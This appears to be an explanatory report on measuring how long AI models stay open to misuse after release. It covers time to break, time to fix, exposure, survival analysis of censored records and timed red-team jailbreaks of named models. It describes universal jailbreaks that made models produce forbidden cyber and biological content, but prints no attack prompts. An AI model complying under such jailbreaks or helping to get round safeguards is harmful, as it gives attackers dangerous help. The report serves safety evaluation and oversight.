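# Measuring the lag between AI capability releases and working safeguards

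## What is being measured

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release more capable general-purpose AI models every few months. Some of the models' abilities, such as finding flaws in software or writing laboratory protocols for work with viruses, are useful to attackers as well as to everyone else. Developers therefore add safeguards against misuse. A safeguard may arrive late, arrive on time but fail within days, or hold for months. Officials and forecasters who follow these releases mainly want to know how long a dangerous ability is available after a release without a working safeguard.

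The delay is worth measuring even if no safeguard lasts for ever. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every model with that ability is protected. Strong safeguards on the leading models still give defenders time. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of an ability, or anticipate it, and when malicious actors can make practical use of it. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen their defences, and each day that a leading model's safeguards are missing or broken shortens it.

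### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, ban accounts and limit who gets access. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Classifiers sometimes block harmless content and sometimes let dangerous content through, and developers choose which mistake to favour. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this band of over-blocked requests the safety margin.

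A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It worries developers more because an attack usually takes many steps, and someone with a universal jailbreak can get help with nearly all of them. Developers now often use several layers of safeguards, yet attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

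Red teams are testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Some work for the developer and some for government institutes or outside firms. Many developers also run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Some have also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards.

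### One line of events

Nine events are enough to describe how any model and its safeguards fare against misuse.

| Event | What happens | Who can date it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability present | The model becomes able to give the dangerous help | Nobody exactly |
| Ability detected | A test shows the ability | The tester |
| Safeguard ready | The developer finishes a matching safeguard and switches it on | The developer |
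| Release | Outsiders get access | Everyone |
| First break | Someone finds a working jailbreak | Whoever found it |
| Report | The developer learns of the jailbreak | The developer and the reporter |
| Fix | The developer deploys a remedy | The developer |
| Fix verified | Someone repeats the attack and it fails | The tester |
| Next break | Someone finds another way through | Whoever found it |

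The first two events can happen far apart because a test shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools. The score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. With less effort, the testers would have dated the same ability later or missed it.

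Detecting an ability and checking a safeguard also require different tests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests run before any safeguards are in place from tests run on the protected model. The first kind shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards hold. The researchers, at the safety non-profit FAR.AI, found in July 2025 that most companies reported only one of the two. If a company reports only the protected test, an outsider can't tell whether a model that gives no dangerous help has good safeguards or simply lacks the ability, in which case the test shows nothing about the safeguards.

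Real cases do not always follow the order in the table. A developer may discover the ability only after releasing the model, or a red team may break a safeguard before launch. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, have no real fix because the developer cannot patch copies that it no longer hosts.

### Four intervals

Time to break is the time until the first working jailbreak, measured either in hours of work from the start of an attack or in calendar days from launch. The two can differ widely, because a safeguard that would fall to eight hours of skilled effort may last for weeks if nobody skilled makes the effort. The hours of work also depend on what the tester already knows, since someone who knows a suitable public attack starts far ahead of someone who has to invent one. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, who used time to attack throughout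 the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, called it "a pretty rough metric".

Time to fix is the time between the report of a jailbreak or misuse and the deployment of a remedy. Persistence is how long a known jailbreak keeps working across updates and new models. A jailbreak can outlast the fix, since a patch may block one wording but miss a close variant, and an old jailbreak may work again on a successor model. Mitigation lag is the time between the evidence that a model has a dangerous ability and the deployment of a matching safeguard.

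None of the four is, on its own, what the official asked for. That quantity, which might be called exposure, combines parts of them:

*exposure = days from release until a matching safeguard is in use (zero if the safeguard came first) + days on which at least one known jailbreak works*

The second term starts when someone breaks the safeguard, while time to fix starts only when someone reports the break. A jailbreak that its finder keeps private or sells can therefore add weeks of exposure that records of fix times don't include.

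Take an invented model, Heron, which a company releases in March and replaces with a stronger version in September.

| | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability detected | 2 February | 1 July |
| Safeguard ready | 23 February | 30 August |
| Release | 2 March | 1 September |
| First break | 5 March | 11 October |
| Report | 6 March | 12 October |
| Fix | 8 March | 2 November |
| Fix verified | 4 May | 3 November |
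| Mitigation lag | 21 days | 60 days |
| Time to break, from release | 3 days | 40 days |
| Time to fix | 2 days | 21 days |
| Persistence | 60 days | 22 days |

The quick patch of 8 March blocked only the wording in the report. The same jailbreak, lightly reworded, still got through until a second patch on 4 May, which testers confirmed that day. The slower patch for Heron 2 worked on the first attempt.

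From Heron 1 to Heron 2, time to break and persistence improved, while mitigation lag and time to fix got worse. The company could truthfully have advertised two-day fixes for Heron 1 during the two months in which the jailbreak kept working, and a critic could truthfully say that the company had since become ten times slower at fixing. Exposure fell from 60 days to 22. Mitigation lag added nothing to exposure for either version because the safeguard was ready before each release. If the company had released Heron 2 on 1 July, the day of the test, the same lag would have meant 60 days of open access. If nobody has broken Heron 2 again by December, the time to its next break is a censored observation, meaning that only a minimum is known, and averages that ignore this will be misleading.

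A day of exposure also carries more risk for some harms than for others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, a figure the paper calls arbitrary. The paper then simulates the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Amateurs in the simulation need a long time to complete an attempt, so the estimated risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, and a one-month response is fast enough. The three months come from example settings in what the paper calls a toy model, but it is still sound to compare the time a fix takes with the time an attacker needs. If a jailbroken model could help someone do large-scale damage within a few days, a month would be far too slow. The paper leaves such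 fast harms as an open problem.

### What counts as working

The date on which a safeguard counts as ready depends on how a working safeguard is defined. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to settle this before gathering evidence, by stating what their safeguards must prevent and, preferably, against which attackers and under what assumptions. It also asks them to plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

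Testers disagree on how well a jailbreak must work to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires success in more than 75% of attempts in at least one of five misuse domains. The UK AI Security Institute looks for answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a simple procedure that turns a question into a prompt whose answer matches what unrestricted access would give. A method that worked on 80% of cyber requests and nothing else would count as universal and end the timing under the *AI Security Leaderboard* threshold, but arguably not under Clymer and colleagues' definition.

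The choice of attacker matters at least as much. Clymer and colleagues worry about a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Published attack times mostly come from experts, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. Expert times therefore probably understate how long a novice would need working alone. They don't apply once somebody has posted the jailbreak online, because the novice can copy it.

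A model's time to break also depends on the kind of harm, so a figure quoted without naming the domain is almost meaningless. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, the area that developers defend most heavily, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

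Few cases are dated this well, but the intervals still depend on what counts as a break and what counts as a fix. Anthropic regarded the jailbreak as minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and as of 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested on 26 June, with the administration citing a report from a "highly credible trusted partner". Time to break was at most three days if any bypass counts, but had not ended by the end of June if only a universal jailbreak does. Suspending access is a safeguard under the definition used here, and it came within three days of release, while the new classifier reached users about three weeks after release.

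In July Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, noting that the industry had no agreed one. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. In one worked example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same behaviour today rates zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. On this view, exposure can end without any fix because other tools can now do what the model did. That seems right as an account of risk, but it means a tester needs to record when a jailbreak was graded and what tools were available then, or later readers will not be able to compare the grades.

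### The missing record

No agreed public dataset of these intervals appears to exist. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) attributed much of the uncertainty about safeguards to a shortage of shared metrics for their real-world performance over time. Little had changed by August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that confidentiality agreements and private grading hide from the public how quickly developers respond. They want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model.

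The nearest thing to a common record is FAR.AI's leaderboard, for which Timm and colleagues attacked four models with the same toolkit in July 2026. It measures the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard gives only a statistical lower bound on their costs. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out, and the costs may eventually form a series that others can compare with release dates. The series will not include the dates when anyone reported a jailbreak or when a developer fixed it. Researchers have to look for those dates in system cards, red-team reports, bounty results and company announcements, most of which cover only a few of the nine events.

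## How to calculate a lag from incomplete records

Some safeguards have not failed yet, and the newest have had only a few weeks in which to fail. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with many patients still alive. They use survival analysis, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to study device failures and insurers use to price life insurance, as the course text *Introduction to Survival Analysis* explains. The method suits anything that begins on a known date and may later end, so it can be used to estimate how long a jailbreak goes unfixed or how long a safeguard lasts before someone first breaks it.

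### Survival, hazard and censoring

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a safeguard is still unbroken after time t. It starts at 1 on the day of release and never rises. The median lifetime is the time at which S(t) reaches one half.

The hazard rate is the chance that a safeguard breaks at a given moment, provided it has lasted until then. If 40 safeguards are intact at the start of day 10 and attackers break two of them that day, the hazard rate for day 10 is 5%, no matter how many safeguards were broken earlier.

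A censored observation, such as a safeguard that was intact when someone last checked it, gives only a minimum lifetime. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published what is still the standard way to use such cases:

*S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time, up to t, at which a break occurred*

Here d is the number of safeguards broken at that time, and n is the number still unbroken and under observation just before then. A censored case counts in n until the last day anyone checked it.

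Suppose a company has made six releases. Attackers broke four of them, on days 1, 2, 5 and 20 after launch. The other two were still unbroken when last checked, on days 30 and 60.

| Day | Unbroken just before (n) | Broken (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.33 |

The Kaplan–Meier curve falls to one half on day 5, so the median lag is 5 days. With only six cases, this estimate is imprecise. The rough 95% range for the share of safeguards that take longer than 5 days runs from 10% to 90%. The curve also stays at one half until day 20, so some statistical software would give the median as 12.5 days, the midpoint of that flat stretch.

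If an analyst drops the two unbroken releases, the remaining times are 1, 2, 5 and 20 days, with a median of 3.5 days. That median describes only the safeguards that were broken. The error grows as safeguards improve, because the analyst drops more unbroken releases.

It is easy to leave incomplete records out of a median by mistake. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models, repeating each prompt word for word up to ten times and counting tries instead of days. Llama 3.2 resisted 90% of the prompts through all ten tries, so its median cannot be ten or fewer. Phi-3 Mini resisted 57% through five tries and 48% through ten, so its median must lie between six and ten. Yet Topol reports a median of two tries for both models. The published medians seem to cover only the prompts that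 worked, which makes the two models look equally weak.

When most cases are censored, the Kaplan–Meier curve may never fall to one half, leaving no median to report. An analyst can then use the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to a chosen cut-off. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for AI agents followed for at most 20 steps. For the six releases, the area up to day 30 is 14.7, so a safeguard was unbroken for an average of 14.7 of its first 30 days. Two developers' figures are comparable if they use the same cut-off.

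The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that cases that leave observation would have gone on much like those that remain. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) states this assumption in its study of exploits, which are attack code that uses a software flaw. A private group had built them on flaws unknown to the public, and many were still secret when the study ended. The group also withheld an estimated 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. These were presumably still secret too, so omitting them probably made the estimated lifetimes too short.

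With AI models the bias could go the other way. If a developer withdraws a model because its own staff have found a jailbreak, an outsider will record its safeguard as unbroken when last seen. That record also means little if nobody was trying to break the safeguard.

### What "half-life" assumes

A third method assumes that the hazard is constant. The six releases were unbroken and under observation for a total of 1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 30 + 60 = 118 days, and four of them broke, so the best estimate of the hazard is 4/118, or 3.4% a day. The half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by that rate, or 20.4 days.

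So the same record gives 3.5, 5 or 20.4 days. The last figure is high because the calculation spreads the four breaks evenly over the 118 days of observation, when most came early. In the first five days after launch, the releases were observed for a combined 23 days and three broke, a rate of 13% a day. Only one broke in the other 95 days, a rate of about 1% a day. The two long-lived releases pull the half-life up to 20.4 days, although half the group had broken by day 5. The early cluster could still be due to chance. With a constant hazard of 3.4% a day, three or more of six releases would break that early about one time in twenty.

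The word "half-life" comes from radioactive decay, where the rate really is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that a constant rate makes the median remaining life the same at any age. A safeguard with a true half-life of 20 days that had already lasted a year would still have an even chance of failing within the next 20 days.

Ord wrote about agents that fail partway through a task, with time measured by how long a human would need for the same work. A constant hazard fitted the early data fairly well, but later analyses found that the hazard declined as tasks went on. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably have no half-life after all.

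A declining hazard in a pooled record can mislead, because the pooled hazard can fall even when no safeguard becomes safer with age. Suppose that half of all releases are weak, with a 20% chance of breaking each day, and half are strong, with a 1% chance, and that these chances never change. The pooled hazard still falls from 10.5% on the first day to 3% on day 11 and 1.3% on day 21, because the weak releases break sooner and drop out.

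*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that when the commonly fitted pooled curves have a declining hazard, the hazard within each task may be declining, constant or rising. In one simulated dataset, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks, and the usual fit still returned a clearly declining hazard.

Zhao learns more by running each task more than once and assuming the runs are independent. Similarly, two red teams could attack the same releases without sharing notes. If the releases that one team breaks quickly also tend to be the ones the other breaks quickly, then some releases are weaker than others, and at least part of the decline comes from mixing weaker and stronger releases. Calendar records can't be used for this test, because each release has only one first break and everyone may hear about it.

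The choice of method hardly matters when the hazard looks constant. For 127 of the secret exploits, RAND found a Kaplan–Meier median life of 5.07 years, with a 95% range of 3.71 to 7.55. Its constant-hazard model gave a mean life of 6.90 years, which implies a half-life of about 4.8 years. RAND chose that model only after checking that its curve stayed within the uncertainty band of the Kaplan–Meier curve. Anyone who publishes a half-life for safeguards ought to make the same check.

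"Half-life" can be used loosely to mean the time by which half of a group has been broken. This is harmless unless someone doubles the figure to predict when three-quarters will have been broken. For the six releases, doubling gives day 10, but two of them lasted past day 20 and one was still unbroken on day 60.

### Effort clocks and calendar clocks

Any of these calculations can run on an effort clock as well as on a calendar clock. Topol's effort clock counted tries, and others count expert hours or dollars. A simple conversion from effort to calendar time is:

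*days to first break = days before anyone starts + effort needed ÷ effort spent per day*

Suppose a safeguard takes an expert 40 hours to break. An expert who starts at launch and works eight hours a day would break it in five days. A hobbyist of equal skill who starts three weeks later and works four hours each weekend would break it about thirteen weeks after launch. Twenty experts might finish in two hours if they divided the search perfectly. If they all tried the same ideas in the same order, the group would take as long as its fastest member working alone.

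Converting expert hours into calendar time depends on when attacks begin, how many skilled hours a day they receive and whether different people's hours can be added together. It also assumes that real attackers have the testers' skill and tools, and that the target stays the same. A developer that bans the attackers' accounts halfway can stretch 40 hours of work over months. Outsiders can rarely observe any of this, so a calendar figure derived from expert hours is mostly a guess about attackers' behaviour.

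Changes in attackers' interest can change the calendar hazard even if the safeguard stays equally strong. Suppose each expert hour has a 2% chance of producing a jailbreak. If attackers spend 20 hours on launch day, they have a 33% chance of success that day. If they spend only two hours a day a month later, the daily chance is 4%. The success rate may not be constant per attempt either, because some prompts are much closer to working than others, as Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan showed in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026).

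In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, measured how long attacks took to build and how long fixes took to arrive for the same set of software flaws. They had an AI agent turn published fixes for Linux, the system on which Android is built, into working attacks on Android. The successful attacks took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321 in model fees. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones.

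The $321 figure is also censored, because it covers only the 17 of 38 attempts that succeeded. Another 16 stopped at a spending limit of $1,250, so we know only that success would have cost more than that. Including the failures and the initial screening, Shehada and Qian put the cost at $1,692 per working attack, which is still cheap but about five times as much as $321.

### The share of time a model lies open

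Time to break and time to fix combine into a figure that an official can use directly. Suppose a safeguard goes through many rounds of breaking and repair. After each fix it holds for M days on average, and then it lies open for R days on average until the next fix. N rounds take N × (M + R) days, and the model is open for N × R of them. Dividing one by the other gives:

*share of time open = R / (M + R)*

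Reliability engineers use the same formula for machines that are out of service. With R = 3 and M = 30, the share is 3/33, or 9%.

| | R (days) | M (days) | Share of time open | Openings per year | Days open per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 30 | 9.1% | 11.1 | 33 |
| Fixes three times faster | 1 | 30 | 3.2% | 11.8 | 12 |
| Safeguards last twice as long | 3 | 60 | 4.8% | 5.8 | 17 |

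Fixing three times faster helps more here than doubling M only because the factor is larger. The share depends on the ratio of M to R, so tripling M would also have brought it down to 3.2%.

Fast fixes leave about twelve one-day openings a year, while the longer-lasting safeguard leaves about six three-day openings. An attacker who needs two uninterrupted days of help can use all of the three-day openings but none of the one-day ones. An attacker who needs only an hour can use any opening, so fewer openings may be safer even if each lasts longer. A developer would have to know which kind of attacker it fears before choosing where to spend its money.

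The formula requires means, but companies may prefer to quote medians. If nine fixes take one day each and the tenth takes 90 days, the median is one day and the mean is 9.9 days. With M at 30 days, using the median would give 3% as the share of time the model is open, when the true share is 25%.

R, like exposure, is counted from the break, not the report. If the finder waits ten days to report a break and the company fixes it three days after that, R is 13 days and the share is 30%.

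M is harder to estimate, because it is a mean and the longest lifetimes are usually the censored ones. The Kaplan–Meier curve for the six releases never reaches zero, so it gives no mean. The constant-hazard calculation gives 118/4 = 29.5 days, close to the M used here, but it assumes a constant hazard, which the evidence put in doubt. RAND's curve was also incomplete, so RAND relied on the constant-hazard model to get its 6.90 years.

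Several jailbreaks may also be open at once. If three unrelated kinds of jailbreak are each open 9% of the time, at least one of them is open about 25% of the time.

One way around these difficulties is to check for known flaws directly. Shehada and Qian examined the factory software for Pixel phones on the dates Google released it and found that 64% of the versions contained at least one of the studied flaws that was already public. A tester could likewise try a fixed set of known jailbreaks on randomly chosen days and count the days on which any of them worked. The share of days would be a minimum estimate of how often the model can be jailbroken, since the test would miss jailbreaks the tester doesn't know.

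### How software security measures its delays

Researchers have been timing software flaws for more than two decades, and their results depend heavily on which cases they count. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 published flaws. Where public exploit code appeared, it came a median of 2 days after the flaw's publication but a mean of 91 days, because a minority of exploits came very late.

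Both numbers describe only the 3,164 flaws that had public exploit code during the six-year study. The other 96% are unbroken cases, and dropping such cases produced the 3.5 days in the invented example. Across all flaws, the chance of public exploit code within a year was about 4%. "Attackers have code within two days" is therefore a fair summary only of the flaws that attract attention.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports a median of 610 days for nominally the same interval. The researchers, who work at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, studied flaws that attackers are known to have used. For the median, they counted only cases where exploit code appeared after disclosure, and they dated each case by the first exploit code in their own database. Two sensible studies can differ by a factor of 300 because they chose different cases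 and date sources.

The effect of censoring is clearer in delays in fixing. Shehada and Qian followed Linux fixes into the versions of the core Android software that Google publishes for phone makers. The fixes that arrived took a median of 21.5 days, but in 196 of the 397 measurable cases, the fix had not arrived when observation ended. Including those cases raises the median to at least 71.4 days. The figure of 181 days for Pixel phones likewise covers only the eight cases in which a fix reached the phone and leaves out nine that were still waiting.

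The response to a flaw can look quick or slow depending on which interval is measured. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim et al., 2026) examined 94 flaws chosen because public disclosure came at least a year after the first trace. The median time to patch was 9 days, and the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. Maintainers had mostly fixed the code promptly, but users who relied on public notices had no reason to install the fix until disclosure. Similarly, an AI developer that fixes jailbreaks quickly but announces them late would look slow if the lag were measured using announcement dates.

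Even a mature field can have missing or unreliable dates. Of the 3,758 exploited flaws in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database, only 590 had a dated patch, and none had a date for the report to the vendor, so nobody could calculate the time from report to fix for any of them. In 59 cases the recorded patch clearly followed the recorded exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. Most of those intervals run from the day a catalogue listed the flaw to the day a software distributor shipped a fix, so the true dates of exploitation and patching may both be different.

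In an earlier run of the same study, a data feed that supplied 40% of the exploitation dates had labelled the publication of exploit code as actual exploitation. After the researchers relabelled those entries, the median delay from exploitation to patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. They could find the error because their system stores the source of every date. A record of jailbreaks would also need to store its sources, especially if it mixes company announcements with claims on social media.

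The security company StackHawk reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years for 2018 to minus 23 hours for 2026, meaning that exploitation now comes before disclosure on average. The tracker Zero Day Clock calculates similar yearly figures by grouping flaws by the year in their identifiers. This allows many years for late exploits of old flaws to appear but only months for new ones, so trends in such figures need particular care.

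Suppose that half of all exploited flaws took 10 days to exploit and half took two years, and that this never changed. The average for an old year would be 370 days, but the average for the current year would be 10 because the slow half would not have appeared yet. Missing late cases can't explain all of StackHawk's decline, since its median was already close to zero for 2023, a year with ample time for late cases. But they may exaggerate the steepness of the decline in the last few years. A fairer comparison would count, for every year, only exploits that occurred within the same number of days after disclosure. Comparing this autumn's AI models with those of 2024 also requires an equal time window for each.

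### Where the comparison with software fails

A software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, so engineers can change those lines and others can check whether a given version contains the change. But code changes can also remove a flaw unintentionally. RAND found that 21 of 207 exploits no longer worked on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, apparently without noticing the flaws.

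A jailbreak has no fixed location to identify it by, so when a reworded version gets past a patch, someone has to decide whether it is the old jailbreak or a new one. The recorded intervals depend on that decision. In the invented example of Heron 1, a patch stopped the original jailbreak after three days, but a reworded version worked for another 57. This could be recorded as one jailbreak lasting 60 days or as two lasting three and 57 days. The model was exposed for 60 days either way, which is a good reason to prefer total exposure time to counts of jailbreaks and average fix times.

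A model's answers also vary from one try to the next. In Topol's experiment, some prompts failed several times and then worked with the same wording, so a single failed attempt does not show that a fix works. If a jailbreak fails ten times out of ten after a patch, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. The date of a verified fix therefore depends on how many attempts the tester made.

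Deploying a fix is easier for AI developers that host their own models, because they can install a new safety classifier once and it immediately applies to every user. A phone maker has to pass a fix through several versions of the software and then on to each phone, and those later stages took most of the 181 days.

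## Timed attacks by expert testers

An effort clock requires a skilled attacker, a fixed target and somebody keeping time. Developers can arrange this before launch by inviting outside experts to attack a new model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced the best-known times, which appear in its own reports and in developers' system cards. Security firms and FAR.AI have added other results. These tests measure a safeguard's strength more directly than records from after launch, because nobody knows how hard attackers are trying then. But there are few such tests, and their rules differ.

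### The forty-fold figure

AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert had to find a universal jailbreak that made the model comply with most of a set of requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about forty times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the claim to "certain models and categories of harmful requests". The forty-fold figure describes one pair of models in one heavily defended domain, not the whole industry's progress over two years, even though both publications draw on two years of testing and more than 30 models.

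Extrapolating the forty-fold rise gives absurd results. At that rate, the time would have reached 280 hours six months later and 11,200 hours after a year, more than five years of full-time work. In 2026 AISI still needed only six hours to break the cyber safeguards of a new OpenAI model. Cyber and biological safeguards differ, but the comparison shows how poorly a single pair of models predicts the next release.

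The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first model with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes went to finding and using it. The second model required a new jailbreak. Without the public weakness, the first model would have taken longer to break, though nobody knows how much longer. The comparison is good evidence that the second developer had dealt with the easy public attacks, but weaker evidence about how much harder it had become to invent a new attack.

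Each time also comes from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, as under the constant hazard described earlier. For two equally strong models, the probability that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 40 that is 1/41, so a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the two times are compatible with a true ratio of five or of several hundred. Having several experts work separately on each model would narrow the range, but it would take a lot of scarce expert time.

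### One model, several times to break

Differences within a single model can be almost as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described a model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some safety classifiers look for only one kind of harm, which leaves other kinds to the model's own training. AISI suggests that domains with few innocent uses may also be easier to defend, because a strict filter there annoys fewer legitimate users.

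Davies used this gap to explain a common confusion, in which a developer publishes a system card showing a very robust model and people post harmful answers from it on social media within hours. The system card and the posts can both be accurate, since the developer may have tested the heavily defended requests and the public may have tried the others. Averaging the two attack times, 10 minutes and five hours, gives a little over two and a half hours, which doesn't describe either kind of attack.

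Jailbreak times also differ between developers. For biological misuse, AISI needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one recent model and about five hours for a recent model from another company. Open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as the least defended closed ones. If the two companies' models can give the same dangerous help, an attacker will choose the one that takes 30 minutes, so the other model's stronger safeguard delays misuse very little. That safeguard matters more when its model is also the more capable one.

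AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. Some researchers had hoped that this problem would shrink by itself, because a more capable model might see through attempts to trick it. AISI used data from a public attack competition that it ran with Gray Swan, a security company, to compare each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a common test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

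Even that weak link may partly reflect money, since companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford better safeguards. The competition measured the success rate of attacks, not the time they took, and GPQA is only one measure of capability. Still, the other results fit well with AISI's explanation that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences and which models it chooses to defend. A developer that releases a stronger model with last year's safeguards therefore cannot count on the extra capability to compensate for them.

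### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI could not check

The clearest case is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April. AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards before release, using malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. After six hours of expert work, AISI had developed a universal jailbreak that made the model produce forbidden content for every request. The jailbreak also worked over many turns in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long job by itself.

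OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. AISI tried to find out whether the final version stopped the attack, but it could not tell because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI published the card with that question unanswered.

In the terms used earlier, this case has a first break, a report and a fix, but no verified fix. If the updates worked, this jailbreak caused no exposure, because the break and the fix both came before launch. If they didn't, GPT-5.5 was open to the jailbreak from its first day. The six-hour figure is no help in telling which happened. The faulty test version isn't evidence that the fix failed, but checking the fix would probably have taken little work, since repeating a finished jailbreak is far easier than inventing one.

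OpenAI also reports in the card that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. That claim does not cover the jailbreak from AISI's test, which the card describes separately. OpenAI says something similar about biology, where experts got the model itself to give harmful answers but a separate classifier caught the relevant jailbreaks. These results are useful, but OpenAI does not say how many hours testers spent on either set of campaigns.

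### GPT-5.6 and repeated rounds of attack

Starting in 2025, AISI attacked prototype safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in repeated rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The two organizations met about once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August. They used the same approach for the GPT-5.6 models in 2026.

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing that OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-5.6, and often needed only hours to develop one. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing attack code, and did not seem to reduce its performance on public cyber benchmarks. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

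The repairs fixed known jailbreaks, but finding another apparently still took little time. An attacker with AISI's skill and access could break each repaired version with hours of work. Most attackers have neither. OpenAI showed the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time, none of which an outsider could see.

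OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark that requires models to reproduce known software vulnerabilities.

The first test, run with blocking switched off, checked whether the jailbreak made the model worse at its tasks, since a jailbreak is of little use if the model complies but does the work badly. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a negligible difference. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI added mitigations, that figure fell to zero.

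Zero here means that one jailbreak stopped working. The 700,000 GPU hours of automated search produced a best attack with a 10% success rate, while a few skilled people at AISI often found a usable jailbreak for the same model family within hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't give a CyberGym score for AISI's jailbreaks, but the amount of computing used in a search is clearly a poor guide to how long a human expert will need, and therefore to how long the safeguards will last.

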